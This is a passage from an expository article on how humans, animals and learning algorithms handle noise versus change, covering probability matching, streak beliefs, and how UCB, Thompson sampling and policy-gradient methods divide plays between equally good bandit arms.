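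Noise makes the rate of change difficult to estimate. Piray and Daw point out that both noise and change make outcomes more variable, but change calls for a higher learning rate and noise for a lower one. A learner can distinguish them by the order of the outcomes, because neighbouring outcomes tend to resemble each other when the hidden mean drifts, and noise weakens this resemblance.

Slow drift is hard to detect from successive outcomes. The difference between two successive outcomes has variance v + 2s, where v comes from one step of drift and 2s from the noise in the two outcomes. At L = 0.01, drift accounts for only half a percent of this variance, but it accounts for a third when the outcomes are 100 trials apart. A learner therefore needs a long record to detect slow drift, and a learner that forgets quickly doesn't keep one.

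Piray and Daw simulated learners that could estimate only one of the two quantities and treated the other as constant. These learners adjusted their learning rates in the wrong direction. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that v is 0.5 and s is 1 at first, and that a learner judges its world by the variance of successive differences, v + 2s. One that is blind to noise always assumes s = 1 and attributes any extra variance to change. One that is blind to change always assumes v = 0.5 and attributes it to noise. The equation for K then gives these learning rates:

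| World | Fully informed | Blind to noise | Blind to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (v = 0.5, s = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| More noise (v = 0.5, s = 3) | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| More change (v = 1.5, s = 1) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

The error is even larger when the odds are fixed. If v is 0 and s is 3, the correct long-run learning rate is zero, but the noise-blind learner settles at 0.83, so its estimate nearly copies the last outcome. The noisier the environment, the more closely this learner follows chance outcomes. A change-blind learner makes the opposite error and keeps relying on an old estimate after the odds have changed.

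Animals seem to take both change and noise into account. In one experiment that Piray and Daw simulate, rats learned that a tone predicted a shock. After a long consistent run, the shock failed to arrive a few times, and the rats then learned faster. But animals take longer to stop responding to a cue once the food ends if the cue had brought food only half the time from the start. Piray and Daw's model attributes the missing shocks to change and the missing food to noise.

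It is less certain how well people can tell noise from change. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, varied the two separately for 70 people choosing between two shapes. Participants raised their learning rates when the wins and losses changed faster, but they didn't consistently lower them when outcomes were noisier, and when change was slow, more noise raised them. A Bayesian learner produced a similar pattern when the researchers made its estimates of noise and change coarser, so participants may have understood how to adjust to each kind of uncertainty but misjudged which kind they faced.

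*Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (Fang and Piray, 2026) found better results on average. Its 2,532 participants moved a bucket to catch coins dropped by a hidden bird. They raised their learning rates when the bird moved more and lowered them when the wind was stronger. The story described both sources of variation, which may have made the task easier. But 349 people clearly reacted to noise as if it were change, and 315 reacted to change as if it were noise. Only 526 met the researchers' strict criteria for adjusting correctly to both, and the rest fell in between.

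### Agents that learn how fast to learn

An artificial agent can also adjust its own learning rate. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (Piray and Daw, 2020) adds a second update to the Kalman filter. The first update corrects the estimate of the hidden mean, and the second corrects the estimate of how fast that mean is changing. But this model assumes the amount of noise is known, so it can make the same mistake as the noise-blind learner when that amount is wrong.

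In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent learns its update rule instead of having the designer write it. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the agent first trains on a family of related tasks and learns what they have in common. Given a new task from the family, it works out which one it faces and adapts its policy. The agent is often a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past, or a transformer, which takes the recorded sequence of actions, observations and rewards as input. As *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) explains, this memory lets the agent use earlier results to adapt quickly. The agent can thus behave as if it had a learning rate, although nobody set one for use within the task.

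In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks and transformers to predict sequences in which the odds jump at hidden times and stay fixed in between. The networks came close to the best possible Bayesian predictions, as if they were inferring both when the last switch had occurred and what the odds had been since then. Such a predictor can average over a long stable stretch and then discard that average when the evidence points to a switch, so it has no single learning rate.

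These networks predicted sequences and didn't choose actions for reward, but the result suggests what to expect from agents that do. An agent trained only on tasks with fixed odds should learn to use something close to the plain average of past results, as far as its memory allows. One trained on tasks where the odds often jump should learn to give old results less weight. It would then react to chance runs in a bandit whose odds never change, as Yu and Cohen's second learner does, because its training would have fitted it to changing odds.

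## Do people predict from the base rate or from recent outcomes?

In the 70/30 guessing task, people usually learn which side is more common, but most don't choose it every time. Feher da Silva and colleagues had 84 young adults make 300 guesses without telling them that the draws were independent. In the last 100, participants chose the majority side 77% of the time, which would make them right on about 61% of trials.

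This is somewhat better than strict probability matching. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues found the same tendency when they varied the odds from 5% to 95%. For example, their subjects predicted an outcome with a 55% chance about 60% of the time. People can also do worse. In *Does Explicit Expectation Really Affect Preparation?*, participants were right only 42% of the time, although always naming the most frequent stimulus would have made them right 60% of the time.

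In Feher da Silva and colleagues' data, 65% of the last 100 guesses named the side where the previous ball had appeared. Someone who ignored the previous ball and chose the majority side 77% of the time, as participants did on average, would do so on 61% of trials. The two averages imply that participants guessed the majority side about 80% of the time after a majority ball and 70% after a minority ball. The base rate therefore had much more influence than the last ball. But a 10-point difference is too large for people keeping a plain average of the more than 200 balls they have seen.

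### Four explanations for matching

One explanation is that people search for patterns. Wolford and colleagues, whose work Feher da Silva and colleagues review, altered a sequence to make it look more random, though this made it less random. People then chose the majority side more often. Gaissmaier and Schooler found that people whose choices more closely matched the outcome frequencies when there was no pattern were more accurate when there was one. Their pattern repeated every 12 outcomes, eight of which were the same, so someone who always chose the more common outcome would be right two-thirds of the time, while someone who knew the pattern would be right every time. Looking for patterns therefore slightly lowers accuracy in a random task but can raise it much more when a pattern exists.

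But Koehler and James ask why people don't choose the majority side while they search for a pattern, since they would see the same balls and lose nothing. Saldana and colleagues also cite evidence that people still match when they see only the overall counts and make all their predictions together, which leaves little opportunity to search.

People may instead believe that the odds change, as in Yu and Cohen's model, and so rely on recent outcomes. Feher da Silva and colleagues suggest that this belief could come from a failed search for a perfect rule. Someone who expects to find such a rule and keeps guessing wrong may conclude that it has changed.

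A third possibility is exploration, or trying a less promising option to learn about it. Exploring is pointless in the ball task because each ball shows which guess would have won, but people may do it anyway if they think there is more to discover. People performed better when experimenters repeatedly told them that they could not predict every outcome. In a different task, *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* reports that people searching for a hidden goal spent more time in the random part of an environment as their first search went on.

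The last explanation is that people use a mental shortcut called expectation matching. They expect about seven left balls in ten, so they guess left about seven times in ten without considering whether this is a good strategy. When researchers gave students a list of strategies for such a task, most picked matching. But much of this evidence comes from experiments that describe the odds and ask for all the guesses at once. For example, people might guess the results of ten rolls of a die with seven green faces and three red ones.

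Rewards after each guess may weaken people's tendency to predict from recent outcomes. In the first 100 trials of Feher da Silva and colleagues' experiment, participants became more likely to choose the majority side for three trials after a minority ball, then less likely on the fourth. Minority balls appeared 30% of the time, so participants may have felt that another was due after three or four trials. This dip did not appear in the last 100 trials.

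### How a model separates the causes

To estimate how much each cause matters, Feher da Silva and colleagues fitted a reinforcement-learning model that can search for patterns. The model remembers the last k outcomes and keeps a separate score, E, for each side for every possible history of that length. At k = 0 it ignores the order of outcomes and has one pair of scores. At k = 1 it has one pair for trials after a left ball and another for trials after a right ball, and at k = 2 it has four pairs.

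After each ball, the learner updates the scores for the history that came before it:

E(new) = AρE + u

Here u is 1 for the side where the ball appeared and 0 for the other. The scores for all other histories shrink from E to AE. The forgetting parameter, A, therefore shrinks every score, while the recency parameter, ρ, discounts old evidence about a history only when new evidence about the same history arrives. Both parameters lie between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 means no loss.

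The learner turns its two scores into a guess using the same formula as the Q-learning agents fitted to the monkeys, but with θ in place of 1/T. A low θ therefore makes its guesses nearly random.

Pattern search makes people's guesses depend on the most recent outcomes. Recency gives more weight to newer evidence about what follows those outcomes, and exploration makes people sometimes guess a lower-scoring option. One person's 300 guesses are too noisy to separate these effects reliably, so the researchers fitted the data from all 84 participants together. They estimated that 85% of people searched for patterns, nearly all of them using only the last one or two outcomes.

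They then simulated new participants using the fitted settings, removing one cause at a time. The last column of the table below shows their results converted to expected accuracy at 70/30 odds.

| Simulated participants | Majority choices, last 100 trials | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 76% | 60% |
| Without pattern search | 82% | 63% |
| Without recency | 89% | 66% |
| Without exploration | 94% | 68% |

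Feher da Silva and colleagues report that removing pattern search increased majority choices by 6%, removing recency by 13% and removing exploration by 19%. So pattern search, though very common, did little damage. It mainly slows learning by dividing the evidence among several histories. For example, only about 27 of 300 trials follow two minority balls in a row. A simulated learner that searches for patterns but has no forgetting or recency still ends up maximising.

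Longer patterns would do more harm. Plonsky and colleagues proposed that people consider as many as 14 previous outcomes, which can form 16,384 different histories. Someone doing this would base each guess on very few examples and could end up matching. But working memory holds only about four items, and the participants who provided the data for that proposal had only 100 trials.

The gains in the table cannot be added together because they total more than the 24 points separating the fitted participants from perfect maximising. Recency and exploration overlap because discounting old evidence keeps the scores, and so the differences between them, small, which makes guesses more random. At the median settings (A = 0.99, ρ = 0.96, θ = 0.23), a learner with k = 0 ends up with scores that differ by about 8 and chooses the majority side roughly 86% of the time. With ρ = 1, the difference approaches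 40 and the learner almost always chooses the majority side. Much of the harm from recency in this model therefore comes from noisier guesses rather than from following the latest balls.

Feher da Silva and colleagues also use "exploration" broadly, for everything that pattern search, recency and forgetting don't explain, including plain guessing. They did not experimentally manipulate any of the causes. The 19% figure is better read as the effect of unexplained randomness than of curiosity.

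### Is matching the default?

Saldana and colleagues found that people relied on matching less when the task was harder, the opposite of what we would expect if matching were an easy shortcut. Their participants chose between two shapes that were rewarded 70% and 30% of the time or, in the harder task, among three that were rewarded 70%, 15% and 15% of the time. In the last 60 of 240 trials, 5 of 20 people were maximising with two shapes, compared with 12 of 20 with three. With twice as many trials, 13 of 39 were maximising with two shapes and 26 of 39 with three.

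Matching also earns less reward with three shapes, because it is right only 53.5% of the time. Saldana and colleagues tested whether this mattered by running a version in which people corrected each wrong choice and still received the reward. The difference between two and three shapes remained. They conclude that people match because they are looking for patterns, and give up sooner when there are more patterns to consider. The last two outcomes can form four histories with two shapes but nine with three.

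Guinea baboons doing the same tasks for food maximised with both two and three shapes. At first their choices resembled matching, but most had switched to maximising by the second block of 240 trials, so their much longer training does not fully explain why they differed from people. When a wrong choice led to a correction and then food, the baboons' choices affected how soon they got food but not whether they got it. Only 2 of 13 baboons maximised under this condition, and most settled on touching the same part of the screen, whichever shape was there.

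Earlier experiments found that young children, monkeys and rats also tend to maximise, while pigeons, fish and cockroaches match. Primates therefore do not all match by default, and matching may have different causes in different species.

Saldana and colleagues attribute human matching to pattern search, whereas Feher da Silva and colleagues estimate that pattern search lowers performance only slightly. The disagreement is partly about definitions. In the model, pattern search means using connections between outcomes that have already appeared. A person who tries out a newly invented rule ignores those connections, so the model classifies this as exploration. Some of the large loss in performance attributed to exploration may therefore come from people testing ideas about patterns.

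### How earlier outcomes pull and push predictions

Prat-Carrabin and colleagues asked 20 people to predict which of two rods lightning would strike. Each block of trials represented a new town with its own fixed odds, and people watched 200 strikes there before predicting another 200. At all 19 probabilities tested, they predicted an outcome more often if it had just occurred. The effect was strongest when the odds were nearly even. People were usually also more likely to predict an outcome if it had occurred on the strike before last.

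The third-to-last outcome could make people less likely to predict that outcome again. For two outcomes A and B, people predicted A less often after the sequence A-B-A than after B-B-A, although A-B-A contains more As. The difference was statistically significant at eight of the probabilities, all between 25% and 75%.

This makes sense if people keep track of what usually follows each outcome. Both sequences end in A, but only A-B-A contains a recent example of A followed by B. Someone who counts such pairs, and gives less weight to older ones, will lean towards B after A-B-A. The result fits Feher da Silva and colleagues' estimate that most people consider the last one or two outcomes.

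Of the models Prat-Carrabin and colleagues tested, only those that counted transitions and penalized precise beliefs reproduced the reversal. Models that penalized representations of unpredictable environments were a better fit to the overall behaviour of 60% of the subjects. But they never produced the reversal, although it appeared even among the subjects they fitted best.

The researchers propose that a limit on mental precision keeps beliefs from settling. They present this account as a challenge to the idea that people expect the world to change. People can adapt to how often their environment changes, and that idea doesn't explain why they fail to adapt to one that stays the same. But the reversal alone doesn't show which account is right, because someone who believed that the transitions were changing would also discount old pairs and could make the same predictions. The subjects knew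 when they had moved to a new town, but nobody told them that the odds within each town were fixed.

### The gambler's fallacy and the hot hand

A streak can lead people to opposite predictions. Someone who commits the gambler's fallacy expects black after several reds at roulette. A basketball fan who believes in the hot hand expects a player to do better than usual after several successful shots.

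In *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, Rao and Hastie (2023) tested whether the difference depends on what people think produces the outcomes and how much they know about the base rate. In six experiments, 1,351 participants saw sequences of eight outcomes and predicted the ninth. The outcomes were red or blue balls from a bingo cage, or rises and falls in an investment analyst's portfolio or a company's share price. The key sequences ended in streaks of two to seven identical outcomes.

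Two experiments gave no base rate, two gave a fixed rate of 50%, and two said that the rate was equally likely to be 25%, 50% or 75%. One experiment in each pair asked for a probability, with these average results:

| Stated base rate | Bingo cage | Analyst or company |
|---|---|---|
| None | Longer streaks more likely to continue | Longer streaks more likely to continue |
| Fixed at 50% | Streaks likely to end | Streaks of four or more likely to continue |
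| 25%, 50% or 75% | Longer streaks more likely to continue | Longer streaks more likely to continue |

The other experiment in each pair asked people to choose the next outcome. They predicted the end of a streak more often in this format, perhaps because they had to give a definite answer even when they leaned only slightly one way. With a 50% bingo cage, only 20% to 30% of people predicted that a streak would continue.

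When the base rate is uncertain, expecting a streak to continue can be good reasoning. Suppose the chance of a rise is 25%, 50% or 75%, each equally likely beforehand, and someone sees one fall followed by seven rises. The sequence is much more likely at 75% than at the other rates, so by Bayes' rule the chance of another rise is about 72%. People's average ratings were fairly close to what Bayes' rule gives, although their ratings for the analyst were about 10 points too high after long streaks. This excess did not appear when people chose an outcome instead of giving a rating, so the experiments give little support to the idea that people expect human performers in particular to have a hot hand.

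Rao and Hastie favour the economist Matthew Rabin's explanation of why people expect the bingo cage's streaks to end even when they know the rate is 50%. In his model, people reason as if someone were drawing balls from a small urn without putting them back. If the urn starts with five red and five blue balls, three reds in a row leave two reds among seven balls, and the chance of another red falls to 29%. But if people are unsure what the urn contained, they can also infer from a long streak that it held more reds to begin with. As a streak gets longer, they can switch from expecting it to end to expecting it to continue.

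People expected the analyst's and the company's long streaks to continue even when the stated rate was 50%, so this explanation needs an extra assumption in those two cases. Rao and Hastie suggest that people took the 50% as an average over good and bad periods, which a bingo cage with fixed contents doesn't have.

People can also have opposite habits that cancel out in the average. In the experiment that asked for probabilities at a fixed 50%, the average rating for the bingo cage hardly changed with the length of the streak, yet 54% of individuals gave lower probabilities of continuation as streaks grew. Shteingart and Loewenstein (2016) found a similar pattern in *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation*, when they asked 30 people to produce 1,000 random heads and tails. On average, a person's last choice had almost no effect on the next. But it significantly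 affected 20 of them, some of whom tended to repeat it while others tended to switch.

### How wrong are these beliefs?

Belief in the hot hand may be partly correct in basketball. A well-known analysis by Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky concluded that fans were mistaken, but Rao and Hastie report that Miller and Sanjurjo later found an error in it. When Miller and Sanjurjo reanalyzed the original data, they found significant evidence of streaks. The earlier analysis had overlooked a bias in short sequences. If many people each toss a fair coin three times and calculate how often heads followed heads in their own sequence, their answers average about 42%, not 50%. A player who does no better than usual after a run of hits may therefore be doing better than expected by chance.

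Short sequences may also help explain the gambler's fallacy. Farmer, Warren and Hahn (2017), in *Who “Believes” in the Gambler’s Fallacy and Why?*, point out that someone tossing a fair coin waits an average of 30 tosses for four heads in a row, but 16 for three heads followed by a tail. Within 20 tosses, the sequence ending in a tail has about a 75% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 48% for four heads. Both sequences appear equally often on average, but runs of four heads tend to overlap, since five heads in a row contain two of them, so they are concentrated in fewer sets of tosses. A person with limited experience may reasonably remember three heads followed by a tail as more familiar, even though the next toss after three heads is always 50/50.

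To test whether experience shapes people's sense of randomness, Farmer and colleagues showed 118 people the same 200 coin tosses in blocks of 5, 10 or 100. When asked to imitate a fair coin before seeing the tosses, people switched between heads and tails about 60% of the time. Afterwards, those who had seen blocks of 10 or 100 switched less often, and blocks of 100 had the largest effect. Blocks of 5 had no significant effect. Watching coin tosses shouldn't improve people's memory, so the change after longer blocks is hard to explain if people switch too often only because they can't remember enough to plan a long sequence.

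At the end, 80% of participants said they would bet on tails after five heads. Three-quarters of them also said that heads and tails were equally likely. These answers are compatible because either bet on a fair coin has the same chance of winning. A preference for tails is therefore weak evidence that someone believes tails is due.

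## What do bandit algorithms do when every option is equally good?

Betting on a coin flip is a bandit problem with two equal arms, heads and tails. Both bets win half the time, so preferring one doesn't reduce the expected reward. Researchers measure such losses as regret, which *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (Praharaj and Khamaru, 2025) defines as the best arm's expected reward minus that of the arm played, added up over all plays. If one arm pays out 60% of the time and the other 50%, an algorithm that plays the worse arm 200 times has a regret of 200 × 0.1 = 20.

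When one arm is clearly better, a good algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays, so it must play the worse arm rarely. When the arms are equal, regret is zero whether the algorithm always plays arm 1 or alternates between the two. Halder, Pan and Khamaru point out in *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) that regret bounds therefore don't show how an algorithm divides its plays between equal arms. Two of the most popular algorithms divide them very differently.

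### UCB and the bonus for neglected arms

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, first plays each arm once. Before every later play, it calculates an optimistic estimate for each arm:

average reward so far + √(2 log t / n)

Here t is the total number of plays so far, n is the number of plays of that arm, and log is the natural logarithm. The algorithm then plays the arm with the highest estimate. Suppose 80 of the first 100 plays went to arm 1 and 20 to arm 2. The bonuses are 0.34 and 0.68, so the algorithm plays arm 2 next unless its average reward is more than 0.34 below arm 1's, which rarely happens by chance when the arms are equally good.

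*A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Kalvit and Zeevi, 2021) proves that when two arms are equally good, the share of plays UCB gives each one tends to one half. The same holds when the difference between the arms is too small for the algorithm to detect, which over 10,000 plays means well below 3 percentage points.

But the share approaches one half extremely slowly. After 10,000 plays split 60/40, the less-played arm's bonus is only 0.012 larger than the other's. If both arms pay out half the time, chance typically separates their averages by 0.010, so luck can still keep the split uneven. Kalvit and Zeevi find that the deviation from one half shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log log t / log t), which falls by only about a fifth between ten thousand plays and a hundred million. *From Finite to Countable-Armed Bandits* (Kalvit and Zeevi, 2020) had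 already disproved some researchers' conjecture that the share never settles.

### Thompson sampling and arms that always pay

Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 article on clinical trials, uses random draws instead of an explicit bonus. For each arm it keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over the arm's possible payout rates given the results so far. If each play either wins or loses, and every rate from 0 to 1 is treated as equally likely before the first play, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters wins + 1 and losses + 1. On each play, the algorithm draws one random value from each arm's posterior, plays the arm with the highest draw and adds the result to that arm's wins or losses. An arm with few plays has a wide posterior, so it occasionally produces a high draw and is played again.

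Suppose both arms pay every time. After n₁ plays of arm 1 and n₂ plays of arm 2, Kalvit and Zeevi show that the chance of playing arm 1 next is

(n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2).

The first play is equally likely to go to either arm. If it goes to arm 1, the chance of playing arm 1 again is 2/3, and if that happens, the chance rises to 3/4. Three plays of arm 1 in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Two plays of arm 1 and one of arm 2 can occur in three orders, each with probability 1/12, so their total probability is also 1/4.

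After any number of plays, every possible split of those plays between the two arms is equally likely, so arm 1's final share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In one run out of five, one arm gets at least 90% of the plays. A lopsided split also sustains itself. After 800 plays of arm 1 and 200 of arm 2, the chance of playing arm 1 next is still 80%.

The neglected arm in this example wins every time it is played, but its posterior average is lower because it has been played less. The average starts at one half and rises with each win, so an arm with eight wins in eight plays has an average of 0.9, while one with two wins in two plays has an average of 0.75. For much the same reason, the Q-learning agents in the monkey simulations came to prefer the pictures they had chosen more often.

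When neither arm ever pays, each play lowers the estimate of the arm played. The chance of playing arm 1 next becomes (n₂ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2), which favours whichever arm has had fewer plays, and the split tends to one half. The difference is already clear after three plays:

| Plays of arm 1 in the first three | Arms always pay | Arms never pay | Fair coin toss each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 4% | 12.5% |
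| 1 | 25% | 46% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 46% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 4% | 12.5% |

### Why luck persists

Kalvit and Zeevi's theorem about Thompson sampling covers only these two extremes, because the proof requires constant rewards. For arms that pay some of the time, they ran 20,000 simulations of 10,000 plays each. Under UCB, arm 1's share of the plays clustered around one half. Under Thompson sampling, it ranged from almost none to almost all, and its distribution seemed to approach uniform quickly as the payout rate rose above zero.

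*Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (Yan and Zhong, 2026) explains the imbalance using a version of Thompson sampling whose posteriors are bell curves. With two equal arms, the chance of playing arm 1 next is Φ(z), where z is arm 1's lead in average reward divided by the standard error of that lead, and Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. More plays shrink the lead and its standard error at about the same rate, so z doesn't tend to zero. If arm 1 is one standard error ahead, its chance of being played next is 84%, whether there have been a hundred plays or a million. UCB's bonus contains log t, so it grows relative to the standard error and eventually outweighs any lead due to luck.

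Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, proves that running the bell-curve version longer does not remove the imbalance. When several arms tie for best, their shares of the plays stay random, and the distribution of those shares depends only on how many arms are tied. The number of times the algorithm plays an arm becomes predictable only if that arm is worse than the best or is the only best one. There is still no full proof for the win-or-lose version.

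A lasting preference that results from early luck is superstitious learning. Policy-gradient training can end up choosing only one option, but Thompson sampling usually does not.

Some versions of UCB still have the problem. UCB's worst-case regret is slightly higher than it needs to be, and the MOSS algorithm lowers it by cutting the bonus for arms it has already played often. With two arms and 10,000 planned plays, an arm's bonus disappears once it has been played 5,000 times. Praharaj and Khamaru prove that MOSS and eight related algorithms are unstable, meaning that the number of times they play each arm need not settle around a predictable value. The change that lowers their worst-case regret also leaves a smaller bonus to counteract luck.

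### Incomplete learning

Rothschild (1974) studied a similar problem in economics in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*. A seller can choose from a limited set of prices but doesn't know how well the product will sell at each, and may never find out, even by following the best possible policy. Testing a price again after poor sales costs money now, so the seller may abandon it before learning that the poor sales were bad luck.

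This is called incomplete learning, a term Kalvit and Zeevi apply to Thompson sampling's uneven splits. Rothschild's seller may lose profit by settling on the wrong price. When the arms are equal, the algorithm loses no reward, but it fails to establish that they are equal.

The uneven split can also matter in itself. Kalvit and Zeevi give the example of an online platform that assigns jobs to workers. If two workers are equally good, fairness requires giving them similar amounts of work, but Thompson sampling could give one of them nearly all of it.

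### False differences between identical treatments

Experimenters who use a bandit algorithm to assign treatments usually want to know afterwards whether the treatments differ. Williams and colleagues, who reported the 13% false positive rate mentioned in the first section, simulated experiments with 785 participants and two treatments that each succeeded half the time. In a third of the 5,000 runs, Thompson sampling ended with at least a 90% chance of giving the next participant one particular treatment. The treatments' observed success rates differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when each participant was equally likely to get either.

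They also used Thompson sampling in three university courses, where instructors could watch the assignment probabilities on a dashboard. In one course, students gave two kinds of explanation average ratings of 7.3 and 7.5 out of 10. The difference was far from statistically significant, yet by the end the algorithm had a 77% chance of showing the next student the higher-rated kind. This was partly because the researchers had counted each rating as ten observations. Without that weighting, and with a neutral starting assumption, the probability would have been 60%.

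A standard significance test assumes that the number of people in each group doesn't depend on their results, but a bandit algorithm uses earlier results to assign later participants. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, studied experiments that update the assignment probabilities only between batches of participants. If the treatments differ, the probabilities become predictable as the batches grow, and the usual test becomes reliable. If the treatments are equal, the probabilities stay random and the test statistic doesn't follow the bell curve that the test assumes, so the test is unreliable however large the batches are.

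Companies face the same problem when they compare versions of a web page. *Practical Batch Bayesian Sampling Algorithms for Online Adaptive Traffic Experimentation* (2023) reports that Thompson sampling declares a winner among equally good versions much more often than an ordinary A/B test, which splits visitors evenly.

A stricter significance test produces fewer false positives but also detects fewer real differences. Williams and colleagues found that raising the threshold for significance from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.6 lowered the false positive rate to 4.5%. But when one treatment was better, by 55% to 45%, the stricter test detected the difference in 17% of runs. The ordinary test detected it in 56% of runs with Thompson sampling and 81% with even assignment.

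Using UCB instead makes the ordinary test valid in the long run, because the split of pulls between arms becomes predictable. But this can take very many pulls, because the bias in a tied arm's average shrinks slowly, as the first section explained.

### Widening the posteriors

Halder and colleagues' remedy, Stable Thompson Sampling, multiplies the variance of each posterior by a factor γ, which grows slowly with the planned number of plays. The wider draws make the algorithm less sensitive to small leads. When two arms are equally good and arm 1 happens to be ahead by z standard errors, its chance of being played next falls from Φ(z) to Φ(z/√γ). In their simulation of 10,000 plays, γ was about 9.7, so an arm one standard error ahead would have a 63% chance of being played next instead of 84%.

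They prove that if two arms tie for best, then as the number of plays grows, each one's share of the plays tends to one half and ordinary confidence intervals become accurate. Their theorem covers at most two tied arms. Yan and Zhong extend it to any number and show that γ can grow much more slowly. They also show that adding a UCB-style bonus to each draw works without widening the posteriors.

The repair leads to more plays of inferior arms when the arms are not equal. Halder and colleagues' bound on regret is up to γ times the bound for ordinary Thompson sampling, apart from constants, so regret could be nearly ten times as high at their setting. The repair loses no reward when the arms are equal, but an experimenter doesn't know beforehand whether they are. In Yan and Zhong's simulations with six arms, three of them tied for best, a moderate γ was enough to bring the coverage of 95% confidence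 intervals close to 95%. Larger values increased regret with little improvement in accuracy.

Changing the analysis instead of the algorithm avoids this drawback. Zhang and colleagues estimate the difference between treatments separately within each batch, where the assignment probabilities are fixed, and then combine the estimates. Han keeps ordinary Thompson sampling and replaces the bell curve's cut-offs. When two arms tie for best, a tied arm's error, measured in standard errors, falls between −2.57 and 1.90 in 95% of runs, instead of between −1.96 and 1.96. The range extends further below zero because bandit averages are biased downward. But to choose the right cut-offs, the analyst must know which arms are tied for best, and experiments are often run to find that out.

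## Why does policy-gradient training settle on one option when none is better?

Thompson sampling can split its plays unevenly between equal arms, but it tracks uncertainty about the arm it plays less. Policy-gradient training adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, without tracking that uncertainty, so a lucky reward changes the policy itself.

The policy usually has a form called softmax. Each arm a has a score, θ(a), and the agent chooses that arm with probability

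π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / (sum of exp(θ) over all arms).

The probability of choosing each arm depends only on the differences between scores. With two arms, the difference z = θ(1) − θ(2) equals log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of choosing arm 1, where p is the probability of choosing it. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance of choosing arm 1, 2.2 to 90%, and 4.6 to 99%.

After choosing arm A and receiving reward r, the agent updates every score:

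θ(a, new) = θ(a) + η(r − b)(I(a) − π(a))

Here η is the step size, and I(a) is 1 for the chosen arm and 0 for the others. The agent compares the reward with a baseline, b. If the reward is above the baseline, the chosen arm becomes more likely, and if it is below, less likely. This is a simple case of REINFORCE, a family of algorithms that R. J. Williams described in 1992.

### Two arms that always pay

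Suppose both arms always pay 1, the step size is 1 and there is no baseline (b = 0). The agent starts at 50/50 and happens to choose arm 1. Arm 1's score rises by 0.5 and arm 2's falls by 0.5, which raises the probability of choosing arm 1 from 0.50 to 0.73. If the agent chooses arm 1 again, the probability rises to 0.82, even though arm 2 would have paid the same both times.

If the agent had chosen arm 2 on the second trial, the probability of arm 1 would have dropped from 0.73 to 0.39. An unlikely choice moves the policy further than a likely one but is also less frequent. When the probability of arm 1 is 0.73, its log-odds rise by 0.54 with probability 0.73 and fall by 1.46 with probability 0.27, so their expected change is zero. The update therefore favours neither arm on average, but every choice still moves the policy toward one of them.

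A baseline of 1 stops this, because r − b is then always zero. But it works only because the rewards never vary. If each arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the natural baseline is the average reward, 0.5. A reward of 1 on arm 1 then raises that arm's probability from 0.50 to 0.62, and a reward of 0 lowers it to 0.38.

In general, one update changes the log-odds by 2ηp(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₂) on average, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the arms' expected rewards. The baseline cancels out of this formula, so it cannot change the average direction of learning. For equal arms, the average change is zero and its variance is

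4η²p(1 − p) × the average of (r − b)².

When each arm wins half the time, a baseline of 0.5 reduces the last term from 0.5 to 0.25. No other fixed baseline reduces it further, so half of the random movement remains.

### A random walk that slows near certainty

Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, replaces the separate updates with continuous random motion that has a matching average and variance. When there are two equal arms and the rewards have a variance of 1, his equation gives the log-odds no drift and random noise of size

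2η√(p(1 − p)).

The noise falls from η when p is 0.5 to about η/5 when p is 0.99. A given change in log-odds also has less effect on the probability near certainty. These two effects make a typical change in p about 127 times smaller at 0.99 than at 0.5. Near certainty, the favoured arm's rewards barely change the policy, and the agent rarely chooses the other arm. According to *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), the average squared size of an update with any number of arms is at most 4R²(1 − p), where p is the leading arm's probability and R is the largest possible reward.

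The policy therefore changes quickly when the two arms have similar probabilities and slowly when one arm's probability is close to 1. The average number of trials before either arm's probability first reaches a target with log-odds L is (L²/2 + cosh L − 1)/η², where cosh L is the average of e^L and e^(−L).

| Leading arm first reaches | Average trials, η = 0.1 | Average trials, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
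| 90% | 600 | 60,000 |
| 99% | 5,900 | 590,000 |
| 99.9% | 52,000 | 5.2 million |

At the larger step size, the policy takes an average of 52,000 trials to reach a 99.9% probability of choosing one arm, and both arms have a probability above 10% for only about 3,700 of those trials. Someone who checks the policy at a random moment late in training will therefore probably see a strong preference, even though the arms are equal and the preference arose by chance.

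In the continuous model, a policy that has fixated on one arm always returns to 50% eventually and may then settle on the other arm, but the waits tend to become extremely long. Because the log-odds have no drift, a policy at 99% has about a two-thirds chance of reaching 99.9% before it returns to 50%.

Lattimore believes that the continuous model is a good approximation but does not prove it. Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits in Diffusion Environment*, prove that ordinary updates approach the same equation when the noise in each reward is very large compared with its mean. The model leaves out the randomness of choosing arms. If two arms always give a reward of 1, the policy would not change in the model, but it changes at random in the actual algorithm without a baseline.

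### Picking a winner among many arms

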